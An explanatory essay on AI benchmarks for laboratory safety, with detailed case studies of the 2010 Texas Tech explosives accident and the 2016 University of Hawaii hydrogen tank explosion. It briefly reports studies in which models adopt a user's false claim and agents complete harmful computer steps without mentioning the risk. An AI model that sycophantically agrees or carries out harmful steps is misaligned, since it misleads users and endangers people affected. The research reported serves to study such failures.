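With only a picture, 94% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's alarms were correct, but it caught only 47% of the hazardous scenes. With the graph, it caught 95%. When it wrote its own graph first, it caught 68%, but more than a quarter of its alarms were false.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models understand safety but have trouble extracting objects and relations from pixels. The results support this, but the graph also helped because GPT-5 included only the key objects, so a model reading it no longer had to find a torn glove among forty harmless things. Written exam questions give the same help, but a camera on a laboratory wall does not.

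Gemini 3 Pro rejected 125 pictures that human checkers had accepted, and it also took the test. This may have given it an advantage, because the rejected pictures may have been the harder ones.

Training can reduce the problem. The team trained small models to write a scene graph and focus on the relevant part of the picture before answering. Qwen3.5-2B's F1 score on artificial pictures rose from 0.35 to 0.81. On 21 real photographs, it caught one of the 13 hazardous scenes before training and seven afterwards, with no false alarms either time. This is a big improvement for a small model, but it still missed six of the 13 hazardous scenes, which were all simpler than a working laboratory.

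### Checks that block a robot's movements

Even a monitor with perfect vision would only produce warnings, which people can ignore. With robots, software can block a movement before it happens. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) developed such software for AI agents, models that carry out steps themselves through software or laboratory equipment.

LabGuard starts from written rules. Take the rule that nobody should mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A language model translates the rule into a record with six fields:

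| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition to check | The receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

Ordinary software uses this record to check the robot's movements. While the robot works, the software tracks the contents, amount and temperature of each container. If the robot is about to pour acid into a beaker of bleach, the software blocks the movement. No language model is involved at this stage, so safety doesn't depend on a model applying the rule at the right moment.

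In the earlier formula, the chance that the robot follows a warning is close to 100%. This makes LabGuard more like an engineering control than an administrative one, but it doesn't protect a student pouring by hand.

#### Limits on quantity

One type of rule concerns the capacity of containers. Before a transfer, the software checks that:

volume already in the container + volume to be added ≤ capacity of the container

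This would stop a robot from overfilling a flask, but not from making a hundred times too much of an explosive in a large enough vessel, because none of the system's 15 rule types limits how much of a compound to make. The software also rejects any rule that it can't turn into one of its checks. Developers could presumably add a rule type for batch size, but the laboratory would still have to write its limit down. At Texas Tech, the leaders had only mentioned theirs to some students.

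#### How well the checks worked

The most prominent result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% of simulated runs. The system used checks in both cases, but the higher figure comes from a language model with no special training in translating rules and the lower one from the finished translator. The difference therefore shows the benefit of translating rules more accurately rather than of adding the checks.

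A separate test had 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones. The finished system caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios, compared with 7 without a safety layer. Checks based on human translations of the rules caught 54. The other 16 were outside the rule types, so even a perfect translation would have missed them.

One of the missing types would track reactions that give off heat, which matters a great deal when chemists scale up a reaction. Doubling every dimension of a vessel increases its volume eightfold but its surface area only fourfold. Each part of the surface then has to carry away twice as much heat, so a reaction that stayed cool in a small flask can run out of control in a large one.

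Yang and colleagues compared a robot with and without the whole safety layer on a pouring task designed to go wrong. With the layer, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, and the robot completed the task in 40% of runs instead of 10%. They counted violations by replaying each run through the same type of checks that the system uses, so neither count would include a danger that the rules didn't cover. The runs took place in simulation, where the software has exact data on what is in every beaker. A real robot would have to rely on cameras and sensors, and a mislabelled bottle could cause even a sound check to miss a danger.

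### Accidents and emergencies as source material

The three projects above take their content from standards, manuals and expert opinion, and none draws its tasks or rules from accident records. *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) starts from more than 80,000 accident reports from OSHA, the CSB and NIOSH, the US research agency for workplace safety. Most of these reports concern industry, including farming, construction and machinery, rather than laboratories.

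The team kept reports with informative figures and enough text to explain them. An automated process then generated 13,114 questions from these reports, many of which require the model to combine several figures. The process also marked each piece of evidence as visible in the figure, visible but in need of explanation, or available only in the text. This keeps the questions from presenting something investigators learned in interviews as visible in the picture. Another 110,581 questions come from ordinary workplace photographs and cover details such as who is wearing a helmet.

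On a test of 1,000 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.7%, GPT-5.5 87.9% and Claude Fable 5 74.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on questions about causes, with 93.3%. These models are much newer than those in *LABSHIELD*, and their scores show that the best of them can explain a documented industrial accident very well.

Explaining an accident is easier than foreseeing it, though, for models as well as human investigators. A model given figures from an investigation can infer that something went badly wrong, and the answer choices, usually four, narrow down what it was.

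Selecting reports by their figures also affects which causes remain, because a missing machine guard is easier to photograph than a supervisor's absence. Organisational causes are still included, since "management and human factors" is one of the four main categories and 82 of the test questions concern safety management. In an earlier run, Kimi K2.6 answered 64.6% of those correctly, about the same as its overall score of 65.0%. It did much worse on chemical toxicology (43.8%) and biological hazards (42.1%), the subjects closest to laboratory work.

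The training results are a reason to be cautious about all of these scores. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 37.4% before training and 89.0% after training on 8,783 examples with worked reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The team removed training examples that shared a source document or image with the test. Even so, it seems unlikely that fewer than 9,000 examples taught a small model more about industrial safety than GPT-5.6 Sol knows. The improvement probably came at least partly from learning patterns in this kind of question.

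#### Advice after a chemical release

How much harm an accident does also depends on what people do in the first few minutes. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether models could advise emergency crews after a chemical release. Its material came from a chemical database, 46 online quizzes and the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a 400-page manual that US crews carry, and included no accident reports.

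The test has three parts, in which models convert between different names for the same chemical, recommend what to do about a fire or leak, and answer multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-4o did best overall, scoring 52.7% for its recommendations and 63.9% on the exams. All six models tested date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

When the guidebook gave a number, such as an evacuation distance, models gave a figure of the right kind in only 20% of cases. A crew told to "evacuate the area" still needs to know how far. A second AI model graded the recommendations and could award half marks to an answer that left out something important, so the total scores are less informative than the errors.

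For answers that did include a number, Surana and colleagues calculated the average relative error:

error = |correct value − model's value| ÷ correct value

GPT-4o's average error was 2.0, and that of ChemLLM, a chemistry model, was 120. The paper treats this as a measure of caution, but it penalises high estimates much more than low ones. Suppose the correct distance is 330 feet. A model that recommends 990 feet has an error of 2, while one that recommends 33 feet has an error of only 0.9, although the second answer could get people killed. An estimate that is too low cannot produce an error above 1. A safety test should report low estimates separately, as *LABSHIELD* does for danger levels.

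GPT-4o also tended to include information the question hadn't asked for. When asked about fire control, explosion risks and evacuation for sodium superoxide, it gave a long answer that added advice on protective equipment and communication but left out one of the main risks, that heated containers might explode.

### Time, procedures and supervisors

Many underlying causes of accidents involve a change from what happened before, a departure from what people agreed to do, or the absence of someone who should have been there. The five projects cover these unevenly:

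| Project | Change over time | Departure from a procedure | Presence of a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LABSHIELD* | Only the order of planned steps | Yes, if the instruction breaks a safety rule | No |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | No | Only visible breaches, such as missing goggles | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, within one run | Yes, including steps in the wrong order | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Only what the reports' figures and text show | Yes, in questions about compliance | Not as a separate category, though management questions could include it |
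| Surana and colleagues | No | No | No |

Chakraborty and colleagues removed ten of the 404 scenarios in LabSafety Bench because a single picture couldn't show a hazard that depended on time or on something invisible. The small number removed suggests that the benchmark's scenarios seldom depend on what happened earlier, which would fit their origin in safety manuals. Chakraborty and colleagues name video as a next step, as do Zhu and colleagues.

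Video would help a model notice a flask that is slowly overheating, but it would help less with procedural drift, which can take months. A recording of one afternoon shows how people work that day, but not whether they used to work differently. To detect drift, a model would need the written procedure or a long record of earlier work.

LabGuard could supply part of such a record because it logs every movement it changes or blocks. If a robot repeatedly tried to skip the same step, the log would show a series of near misses, and someone reading it could investigate before an accident happened. Yang and colleagues didn't test this use.

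Supervision is the largest omission. At danger level 2, *LABSHIELD* rewards a robot for stopping and alerting someone but doesn't check whether anyone is there to respond, so a robot that did this in an empty building at night would get full marks. A fuller test would specify who was on duty and who had approved the work, and would give credit to a model that asked for this information when it was missing.

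## Texas Tech, 2010: a batch about a hundred times over the limit

On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, Texas, lost three fingers and suffered a perforated eye in an explosion. He knew that the material was explosive, but he and a colleague had made far more of it than usual without the knowledge of the professors in charge. Asking who had approved the work might have prevented the accident.

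### What happened

The US Department of Homeland Security funded the laboratory to make and test explosives for a research programme on detecting them. The injured student was in his fifth year of graduate study and had joined the project about a year earlier, having never worked with explosives. According to the CSB, he had no formal training in handling them and prepared by reading the literature on similar compounds. By the time of the accident he was mentoring a first-year student.

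For about a month the two had been making a new compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed enough for several tests and worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once. They didn't consult either of the project's two PIs.

The product came out lumpy. The older student put about half of it in a mortar, added the solvent hexane, and gently broke up the lumps with a pestle. He wore goggles for this, then took them off and walked away. When he came back to stir the compound once more, he left them off, and it detonated. *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010) reports from the university's investigation records that he was at an open bench in the middle of the room with no blast shield, and that the laboratory didn't own one.

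### How large the batch was

| Compared with | Whole batch (about 10 g) | Amount in the mortar (about 5 g) |
|---|---|---|
| The PIs' unwritten limit, 100 mg | 100 times | 50 times |
| The students' usual batches, 50–300 mg | 33–200 times | 17–100 times |
| The research programme's limit after the accident, 500 mg | 20 times | 10 times |
| The Texas Tech PIs' own limit after the accident, 50 mg | 200 times | 100 times |

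Nobody weighed the product, so these multiples are approximate. If the students had made only half as much as they intended, the batch would still have been 50 times the limit.

The 500 mg limit follows US Navy guidelines, which treat that amount as enough to injure someone, but not permanently. The Texas Tech PIs decided that even that much was too risky. A chemist who used to make explosives at Los Alamos National Laboratory told Kemsley that he could have made at most 500 mg there, and a group at the University of Utah allowed only 10 mg of sensitive explosives. The 10 g batch at Texas Tech exceeded all of these limits.

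The students didn't need that much either. Based on the CSB's figures, one heating test would need about 2 mg, another would need about 20 mg, and a test that drops a weight on the sample would need 15 to 20 mg per blow. With ten blows, a full set of tests would use about 220 mg, so 10 grams was enough for about 45 sets.

Accounts differ on how sudden the increase was. The CSB describes a jump from a few hundred milligrams to 10 grams. But another researcher told university investigators that the injured student had been making larger batches since June 2009, first of 1 to 3 grams and then of 5. Those batches may have been of other compounds, since work on this one began about a month before the accident. If the researcher was right, 10 grams was only twice what the student was used to, and each larger batch that didn't explode would have made the next one seem more normal.

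### Why wetting the compound seemed safe

The students had found that small samples wet with water or hexane didn't ignite or explode on impact. They assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way when wet. Their observation was correct, but it didn't support that assumption.

A few successes can't rule out a substantial risk. Suppose, to invent a number, that they had struck 20 wet samples and none had exploded. If the chance of an explosion were 14% per blow, they would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing that result:

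(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even a much smaller risk adds up when someone presses on a lumpy powder repeatedly. If each press had a 1% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 50 presses would be about 40%.

The larger batch may also have differed from the samples. Liquid may not reach the middle of a lump, and hexane evaporates quickly, so some of the powder may have been dry by the last stir. An explosives chemist told Kemsley that the lumps could have contained impurities, or a more dangerous crystal form, that hadn't appeared in small batches. He would have tested the lumps separately. Nobody can now tell which explanation is right, because the explosion and the later disposal destroyed the compound.

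Wetting also does nothing to limit the damage if the explosive detonates anyway. Five grams of an explosive holds 50 times as much energy as 100 milligrams. A limit on quantity still protects people when another precaution fails, but the students had replaced that limit with wetting, which they had tried only on small samples. The CSB found that nobody had evaluated the hazards of the scale-up or the use of hexane as a safeguard.

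### An unwritten limit

The PIs relied on senior students to pass the 100 mg limit on to newer ones. None of the students the CSB interviewed knew of it as a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean around 200 to 300 mg. Kemsley, however, reports that the students' adviser had told them to make no more than 100 mg. Both accounts could be true if the students heard the number but took it as a rough guide. Either way, nobody had noticed that batches of up to 300 mg were over the limit.

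The university's written Chemical Hygiene Plan required approval before work with health hazards, such as chemicals that cause cancer, but not before work with explosives. It followed OSHA's laboratory standard, which mainly addresses harm from chemical exposure. An AI assistant that told the students to check the plan would have given a textbook answer, but the plan had no approval rule for their work. The research contract likewise required advance approval for work with human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA, but not for work with explosives.

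Students had no rule for when to consult a PI. The group met every week, but mainly to discuss results. One PI told university investigators that she had assumed the students were making 50 to 100 mg and had never checked. The injured student said he would go to her office when he had questions, so he could probably have reached her, but he didn't see the larger batch as something to ask about.

Several students were left to choose their own eye protection and relied on ordinary prescription glasses, and the PIs made similar choices. Goggles would probably have reduced the student's eye injury, but they couldn't have saved his fingers.

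People outside the laboratory who were responsible for safety had little influence on it. Inspectors often reported violations to the PI and the head of department, but often nobody fixed them. The chemistry department's safety committee had never met before the accident, according to *Changing a Culture*, a set of slides from the department (Casadonte, 2016).

#### The 30-gram near miss

About three years earlier, a student in the same research groups had mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive, three times as much as the later batch. The mistake came out when a PI asked about the amount at a group meeting. The PI immediately divided the material into smaller, less dangerous portions. The student who was later injured saw this.

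The PI's reaction showed that 30 grams was alarming, but 10 grams might have seemed manageable to him because the material hadn't exploded. The CSB's slides on the accident list questions the near miss should have prompted, including whether the group had simply been lucky. Nobody reported the event outside the research groups, and some students in them learned of it only after the explosion. The CSB thinks an accident might have been less likely if the PIs had put the danger of scale-up into written procedures and repeated it to new students.

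Texas Tech introduced a university-wide online system for reporting near misses in 2014, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. People can use it anonymously. Such a system only helps if somebody acts on the reports, and failure to act on reports was also a problem before the University of Hawaii tank explosion in 2016.

### Why general safety training might not have helped

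Most of the department's graduate students, including the injured one, had never taken the university's general laboratory safety class. The department didn't require it and hadn't recorded attendance since 2002. The only safety instruction most of them received was a 1991 video made for undergraduates, shown to them for their work as teaching assistants.

The CSB concluded that general safety training "would likely not have prevented" the accident, and treated the lack of training as a sign of poor safety management. This judgement matters for AI benchmarks because most written tests cover much the same material as a general safety class. If attending the class wouldn't have stopped the students, an assistant that knew only what the class taught probably wouldn't have either.

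The judgement is an opinion about something that didn't happen, and the CSB doesn't argue for it in detail, but it fits the facts. The students already knew that the compound could explode, and the older one put on goggles to grind it. In a general safety class, they would have learned about hazards and goggles, but probably not whether hexane would make 5 grams of a new explosive safe to grind.

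The CSB also criticised the lack of training specific to the research, so it did not treat knowledge as irrelevant. *Communicating Safety Information 2019* (2022), from the American Chemical Society's safety division (DCHAS), goes further and argues that the students lacked the information they needed to prepare for the greater risk of scaling up. That seems right to me. The students didn't know that the 100 mg limit was strict, or that their evidence about wetting didn't extend to a large batch. No general exam could include the limit, because it was a fact about their own laboratory. An exam could test whether students see how far their evidence extends, but a list of hazards would not.

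### Management of change

Chemical companies have a standard safeguard against this kind of mistake, called management of change. Before anyone makes a change, they examine how it could affect safety and decide how to control any new risk. The CSB cites the example of the US Department of Energy's explosives manual, under which contractors must apply in writing for an exemption from a safety requirement. An experienced engineer reviews the request, and approved requests must include a plan for any added risk.

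University laboratories change their experiments too often to send every change to a committee, so they need a way to tell which changes matter. When the CSB investigated Texas Tech, it found no guidance on this for laboratories and asked the American Chemical Society to write some. The resulting guide, *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015), lists scale-up among the changes to look out for. It advises laboratories to set thresholds for scaling up explosives and to decide who can authorise work above them. It also warns that people can become more confident in a precaution because nobody questions it, as happened with the hexane.

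Stanford Environmental Health & Safety's *Scale Up Safety* limits each increase to three times the previous amount. Researchers should get the PI's approval before starting and assess the risks again after each increase. Going from 300 mg to 10 grams under this rule would take four steps, with three chances to reconsider in between.

Laboratories need a fixed threshold as well as a rule about multiples. If the student had already made 5 grams of the compound, doubling that amount would have been within Stanford's limit. One Stanford chemistry group requires extra scrutiny and PI approval for more than 0.1 grams of any material in the most dangerous class of physical hazard. The Texas Tech limit was the same amount, but the Stanford group's rule is in writing and specifies whom to ask.

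Written thresholds would also make an AI assistant more useful, since it could easily compare a 10-gram batch with a 0.1-gram limit. *Performing Hazard Analyses and Setting Triggers for Reevaluation in Lab-Scale Chemical Reactions* (Mattox, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety form that sets such triggers. An assistant with such a form could check each new request against it. Without one, it would have to recognise that the change was large enough to matter.

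### Would an assistant have helped?

People in the laboratory already had the relevant knowledge. The PIs had a limit in mind, and one had stepped in when a student made 30 grams. The researcher who noticed the earlier scale-ups had told the injured student that they were inappropriate. An AI assistant with the same knowledge would have added little unless it raised the issue at the right moment.

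The students probably wouldn't have asked whether the larger batch was safe, because they thought they already knew, but they might well have asked for help making it. That makes this case more hopeful than most, because the assistant would have learned the planned quantity from that request before they made any of the compound. Monitoring their notebooks would have been less reliable, since the CSB found that entries had no dates and didn't always give amounts.

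It is harder to say whether they would have listened to a warning. When the other researcher objected, the injured student reportedly replied that things were "just fine". He also kept carrying samples in glass vials after someone told him metal containers would be better. That researcher apparently never told either PI about the scale-up, though a PI was the person most likely to have stopped it. An assistant might have done more good by getting the students to talk to a PI than by arguing with them about chemistry.

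### An exam question they could have passed

Consider this multiple-choice question:

*A student has to handle a powder that can explode when struck. Which of these generally makes an explosion less likely?*

- A. Warming the powder first
- B. Keeping the powder wet with a suitable liquid
- C. Grinding the powder more finely
- D. Wearing thicker gloves

The answer is B, and the Texas Tech students would almost certainly have chosen it. B is true, but believing it led them to think 10 grams would be safe. The question is fair, but a perfect score on questions like it would not show whether a model would have stopped the students or agreed with them.

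A better question would be, "Wet 200 mg samples did not explode when struck. What does this show about 5 grams?" The correct option would be that this is too little evidence to go ahead without an expert review, which would test the reasoning that failed. But a model could still pick the most cautious option without understanding why, and the question makes the change in quantity explicit.

### A request for one larger batch

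Suppose a student asks an AI assistant how to adjust the procedure to make 10 grams in one batch. The student names the compound and explains that 200 mg batches keep running out during testing, but doesn't mention safety, the PI or a limit.

An obliging assistant would multiply every quantity by 50, suggest larger glassware and perhaps add a reminder about goggles. This advice could all be accurate and still make an accident more likely. The student would no longer have to plan the batch, and planning it might have prompted second thoughts. Neat instructions could also make it look as if someone knowledgeable had checked the plan. If the student then mentioned keeping the compound wet, an assistant that agreed would make a guess look like expert advice.

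A good assistant would hold back the scaled-up procedure and start with the fact that this is 50 times the usual amount of an explosive. Then it would ask:

- Does the laboratory have a limit for this compound, and where is it written down?
- Has the PI agreed to this quantity?
- How much do the tests actually need?
- What evidence is there that the usual precautions work for 10 grams?

The assistant could also help with the original problem. The students worried that batches might differ. They could have checked by testing several small batches separately and comparing the results. Combining the small batches would have recreated the danger. The assistant could offer to draft a message to the PI explaining the problem and asking how much to make. A bare refusal would be less useful, because the student could do the multiplication by hand in a few minutes.

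Research on other kinds of requests suggests that models don't reliably behave this way. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, describe how models can know a safety fact but not mention it when a question is only loosely related to it. They also tested small open models on exam questions with an added claim from the user that a wrong answer was right. The models gave that wrong answer 15.4% of the time. Training them to answer as if the claim weren't there reduced this to 8.1%. A student who says that wetting makes the compound safe makes the same kind of claim.

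*SEAM* (2026) tested AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Kimi K3 completed a harmful step in 38.1% of runs, and in almost all of those its messages contained no mention of a risk. Another model's rate of harmful steps fell from 73.1% to 18.3% when it reasoned at length before acting. None of these tasks involved making explosives, so the percentages don't show how often a model would miss the danger in the student's request.

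A laboratory version of such a test would be fairly easy to write. It would pair each dangerous request with a harmless one that had the same wording and the same increase in quantity. Stanford's guidance notes that 10 grams is a moderate scale for one common reaction but far too much for a highly hazardous reagent, so the number alone shouldn't decide the answer. The score could be:

score = share of dangerous requests questioned − share of harmless requests questioned

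A model would score zero if it questioned either everything or nothing. A harder version would omit the usual batch size, so the model would have to ask for it to judge how big the change was.

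## University of Hawaii, 2016: warnings without follow-up

Unlike the Texas Tech students, who never asked whether their larger batch was safe, Thea Ekins-Coward, a researcher at the University of Hawaii at Mānoa, asked in writing about the dangers of her experiment almost five months before it exploded. On 16 March 2016, she had just filled a tank with hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. The tank exploded as she was switching off its pressure gauge, and she lost her right arm above the elbow.

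The university hired the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety to investigate. *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (Merlic, Ngai and colleagues, 2016) covers the technical causes in one volume and the university's safety programme in another.

### From flowing gas to a stored explosive

Ekins-Coward was a postdoctoral researcher under Jian Yu, whose laboratory grew bacteria on hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide to make material for bioplastics. Since 2013, each gas had come from its own cylinder. The gases mixed on their way into the bioreactor, and the surplus escaped through a fume hood. The mixture was explosive, but it existed only in the bioreactor and the pipes around it.

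The laboratory moved away from this arrangement in steps:

1. In April 2015, it bought a 1-gallon pressure vessel and began filling it with ready-mixed gas to feed bacteria in petri dishes.
2. In October, Ekins-Coward arrived to develop a closed system that would waste less gas. Yu's plan had two supply lines, one for oxygen and one for hydrogen and carbon dioxide.
3. Some time after that, the team decided to store all three gases together in one tank, large enough to feed a culture for three days.
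4. On 6 November, the laboratory ordered a 13-gallon (50-litre) steel tank. The manufacturer sold it for "dry air only" and warned against storing flammable gases in it.
5. From 1 February 2016, Ekins-Coward filled the tank eleven times, always with an explosive mixture.

Each step had a sensible purpose, such as saving gas or keeping the supply uniform. Merlic and colleagues found no documented risk analysis for the tank and blame a series of changes that nobody had examined individually. Adding the tank scaled up the work, as at Texas Tech, but the laboratory was also now storing an explosive it had previously made only as needed.

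The team thought the tank was safe because they kept its pressure well below the 140 psi (pounds per square inch) limit. Staying under that limit keeps a tank from bursting through overfilling, but does not affect whether the gas inside can ignite.

After the accident, the university's vice chancellor for research, Michael Bruno, said that essentially the same experiment had been run 10 or 11 times before, according to Claims Journal's *Hawaii Lab Explosion Likely Caused by Static Electricity* (2016). But the pressure had risen from 37 psi at the first filling to 117 psi at the last. Oxygen had increased from about 20% of the gas in the second filling to 38% in the tenth, because the bacteria needed more of it. Hydrogen ignites more easily at higher pressure and with more oxygen.

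Even ten identical fillings without an explosion couldn't have ruled out a risk as high as 26% per filling. Merlic and colleagues were surprised that the gas hadn't exploded sooner.

### How much more gas the tank held

The day before the explosion, gas ignited inside the 1-gallon vessel. The vessel contained the ignition, and nobody was hurt. The amount of gas in a container is roughly proportional to the container's volume multiplied by the gas's absolute pressure. Absolute pressure is the gauge reading plus the pressure of the surrounding air, 14.7 psi.

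| | 1-gallon vessel | Tank at its last filling |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 3.8 litres | 50 litres |
| Gauge reading | 30–45 psi | 117.3 psi |
| Absolute pressure | 44.7–59.7 psi | 132.0 psi |
| Volume × absolute pressure | 170–227 | 6,600 |

The tank therefore held about 29 to 39 times as much gas, assuming that both containers were at the same temperature, the gases behaved ideally and the petri dishes took up no space. This range is based on the vessel's normal pressures, but the fire department's report gives 27 psi for the filling that ignited, which would raise the ratio to about 42.

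Merlic and colleagues estimate that the tank exploded with the energy of 70.5 grams of TNT. Their figure for the hydrogen in the tank matches a calculation from the gauge reading. Using absolute pressure instead would raise the TNT estimate to about 79 grams.

The damage depends on more than the amount of gas. In the small vessel, the gas burned without detonating, possibly because it hadn't mixed well. In the tank, the flame sped up as it travelled and became a detonation. The first event therefore gave little idea of how bad a second could be.

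### The warnings in order

#### Questions in October 2015

Ekins-Coward sent Yu notes before their weekly meetings. On 21 October, she asked whether to combine hydrogen and carbon dioxide in one cylinder and add the oxygen separately. She had read papers about keeping oxygen below 4.0–6.9% to avoid an explosive mixture, and she asked whether this applied to their work. She also asked whether it would be safe to scale up if they went above the limit on a small scale. Her other questions were about a flameproof lab coat, existing SOPs, and whether she should write a risk assessment, which had been routine for her in Britain.

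Merlic and colleagues found no answers, and no more safety concerns in her later meeting notes or laboratory notebooks. Yu may have answered in conversation, and the investigators could never interview Ekins-Coward. But the work didn't stay within the limit she had asked about. Every filling she analysed contained at least 19.8% oxygen, almost three times the top of the range in her notes.

By then she had taken the university's courses on laboratory safety, hazardous waste and biological safety. She later sued, claiming that on 7 October she had asked Yu for training on compressed gases, and on 21 October for training on the hazards of her particular gases, and had received neither (complaint summarised by the blogger Chemjobber, 2017). The university replied that its training was adequate, according to Civil Beat's *Can a woman who lost her arm in a lab explosion sue* (2018). The university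 settled in 2025 for about $6.7 million.

#### Electric shocks

In the weeks before the explosion, Ekins-Coward told Yu that she was getting electric shocks from the tank and the small vessel. Other people in the building had noticed static too. *More details on the UH-Manoa incident* (Chemjobber, 2016) quotes the fire department's interview with Ekins-Coward, who said Yu told her not to worry about it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that reply as Yu's response to the ignition in the small vessel, but in the interview the reply directly follows her account of the shocks.

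In the second volume, Merlic and colleagues report that Yu did recommend wearing gloves at all times to prevent static, though the researchers often didn't wear them. Gloves would not have drained the charge from the tank, which needed a wire connecting it to the ground.

The shocks were a more serious warning than they probably seemed. A person can barely feel a discharge of 1 millijoule, but hydrogen in air can ignite at about 0.02 millijoules under ideal conditions. Any shock that Ekins-Coward noticed therefore carried at least 50 times the energy needed. Hydrogen mixed with oxygen can ignite at 0.0012 millijoules, which raises the multiple to more than 800. She was safe only as long as the discharges happened outside the tank, away from the gas.

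#### Ignition in the smaller vessel

On 15 March, Ekins-Coward filled the 1-gallon vessel, pressed the button on its gauge and heard a cracking sound. The pressure dropped immediately. When she opened the vessel, she smelled burning and found the petri dishes cracked and singed. She told Yu and another postdoctoral researcher, and Yu strongly advised her not to use the vessel again. The next day she filled the tank for the eleventh time.

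### Why stopping one vessel wasn't enough

Yu's advice would have been reasonable if the vessel itself had been faulty. But the conditions that had just produced an ignition were also present in the tank:

| | 1-gallon vessel, 15 March | Tank, 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide | The same gases |
| Gauge | Ashcroft digital, up to 100 psi | Ashcroft digital, up to 300 psi |
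| Connection to ground | None | None |
| Last action before ignition | Pressing the gauge's button | Pressing the gauge's button |

Merlic and colleagues call the two gauges the same model in one passage and different models in another. The gauges had different pressure ranges but came from the same maker and had the same kind of button and metal housing.

Even the narrow advice was not followed for long. Investigators later found the small vessel in an incubator. It was full of bacterial cultures and at 60.5 psi, well above its usual pressure. They don't say who had refilled it.

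In their view, the ignition should have stopped all work with the mixture and led to a thorough investigation. They recommend that anyone in a laboratory, from an undergraduate to the PI, be able to stop work in such cases, and that the halt extend to similar work elsewhere in the building.

Merlic and colleagues cite research showing that people consider a hazard less risky when they have chosen it, feel in control of it and know it well. This is a plausible explanation for why the work continued, since the laboratory had used the small vessel for about eight months without trouble. But it comes from general research on risk rather than from anything Yu or Ekins-Coward is known to have said about that day. They may simply have thought that something was wrong with one vessel.

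Officials outside the laboratory never heard about the ignition, and a university spokesman told the Star-Advertiser that it should have been reported. Even if it had been, they would have had only a day to act. A near-miss reporting system like the one Texas Tech introduced would have helped only if someone with the authority to stop the work had read the report at once.

### The January inspection

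A university inspector visited the laboratory in January 2016 and noted only problems with documents. The inspection checklist focused on stored chemicals, waste, fume hoods and training records. It had two questions about gas cylinders, both on storage, and none about what researchers did with the gas.

The laboratory passed partly because it stored its hydrogen and oxygen cylinders 6 metres apart, according to an article from *Chemical & Engineering News* reprinted in UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)*. Ekins-Coward later carried the tank across that gap each time she filled it, adding hydrogen on one side of the room and oxygen on the other.

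Merlic and colleagues think the inspector might have discovered the mixture by talking to the researchers. Inspectors at the university sometimes came when no researchers were there. The tank was already in the room, but Ekins-Coward didn't fill it until 1 February, so an inspector who looked inside it in January would have found nothing explosive. A conversation could have revealed the plan for the tank and that the small vessel had held the same kind of mixture for months.

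Hawaii's workplace safety agency initially cited the university for 15 violations. Chemistry World reports that one was for failing to ensure periodic inspections for new or previously missed hazards. The January visit was an inspection, but its checklist covered only hazards that had been anticipated when it was written.

A fixed set of test questions has the same limitation. An AI model given the university's checklist and a camera could have completed every item correctly and still given the laboratory a passing result. To do better, it would have had to check what had changed since the last visit.

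### The technician who repaired the tank

When the new tank leaked during testing, Ekins-Coward took it to an instrument technician at the university. The technician replaced its cracked seals and noticed rust falling out. He assumed the tank was for air. He later told the investigators that he wouldn't have worked on it if he had known it was for hydrogen, because he knew hydrogen tanks had special requirements.

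Merlic and colleagues don't explain why nobody told the technician about the tank's contents. The most likely reason is that the job seemed to be about a leak. The tank was an ordinary air tank and Ekins-Coward had tested it with the building's air supply, so he had no obvious reason to ask about other gases. She may not have realised that the contents mattered to him.

This was probably the best chance to stop the project before the tank held any explosive gas. The technician needed to know one fact about what the researcher planned to do, not more training or a better answer to a safety question. An assistant that had seen both the repair request and the research plan could have told him, but one that only answered questions could have done so only if somebody had asked.

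### A spark in the gauge or static electricity

The Honolulu Fire Department investigated first and blamed the gauge, concluding that pressing a button on it had made a spark inside. This fitted Ekins-Coward's account that both ignitions had happened as she pressed a button. The gauge was not "intrinsically safe". Intrinsically safe devices are designed to release too little energy to ignite flammable gas. Chemjobber noted that the laboratory had used an intrinsically safe gauge in its 2013 set-up.

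The fire department based its finding on the make and model of the gauge, without testing the one that exploded. Merlic and colleagues had an outside laboratory test an identical tank and gauge, the gauge from the small vessel and the surviving parts of the tank's gauge. The results pointed to static:

- A metal diaphragm kept the gas away from the gauge's electronics. It didn't leak, even after the explosion.
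- Neither working gauge produced a stray current when someone pressed its button.
- The button was on a plastic face that didn't conduct electricity. An engineer charged to 4,000 volts could press it without a discharge until he touched the metal housing.
- Paint insulated the tank from the floor, so it could hold a charge for some time.

Merlic and colleagues therefore think Ekins-Coward touched the metal housing as she pressed the button. Static passed between her and the tank, causing a discharge inside the stem connecting the gauge to the gas.

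The static explanation is better supported than the first, but it isn't certain. The room's humidity was usually about 65%, which makes static harder to build up. The investigators couldn't charge themselves by shuffling across a rug at the university, and the successful tests took place in New Mexico at 27% humidity. However, people had felt shocks in the building, which is good evidence that static could build up there despite the humidity. The investigators first saw the accident scene 13 days after the explosion, and the university's lawyers didn't let them cut the gauge open. The *Chemical & Engineering News* article says the tests ruled out everything except static, but Merlic and colleagues say they can't exclude a stray current.

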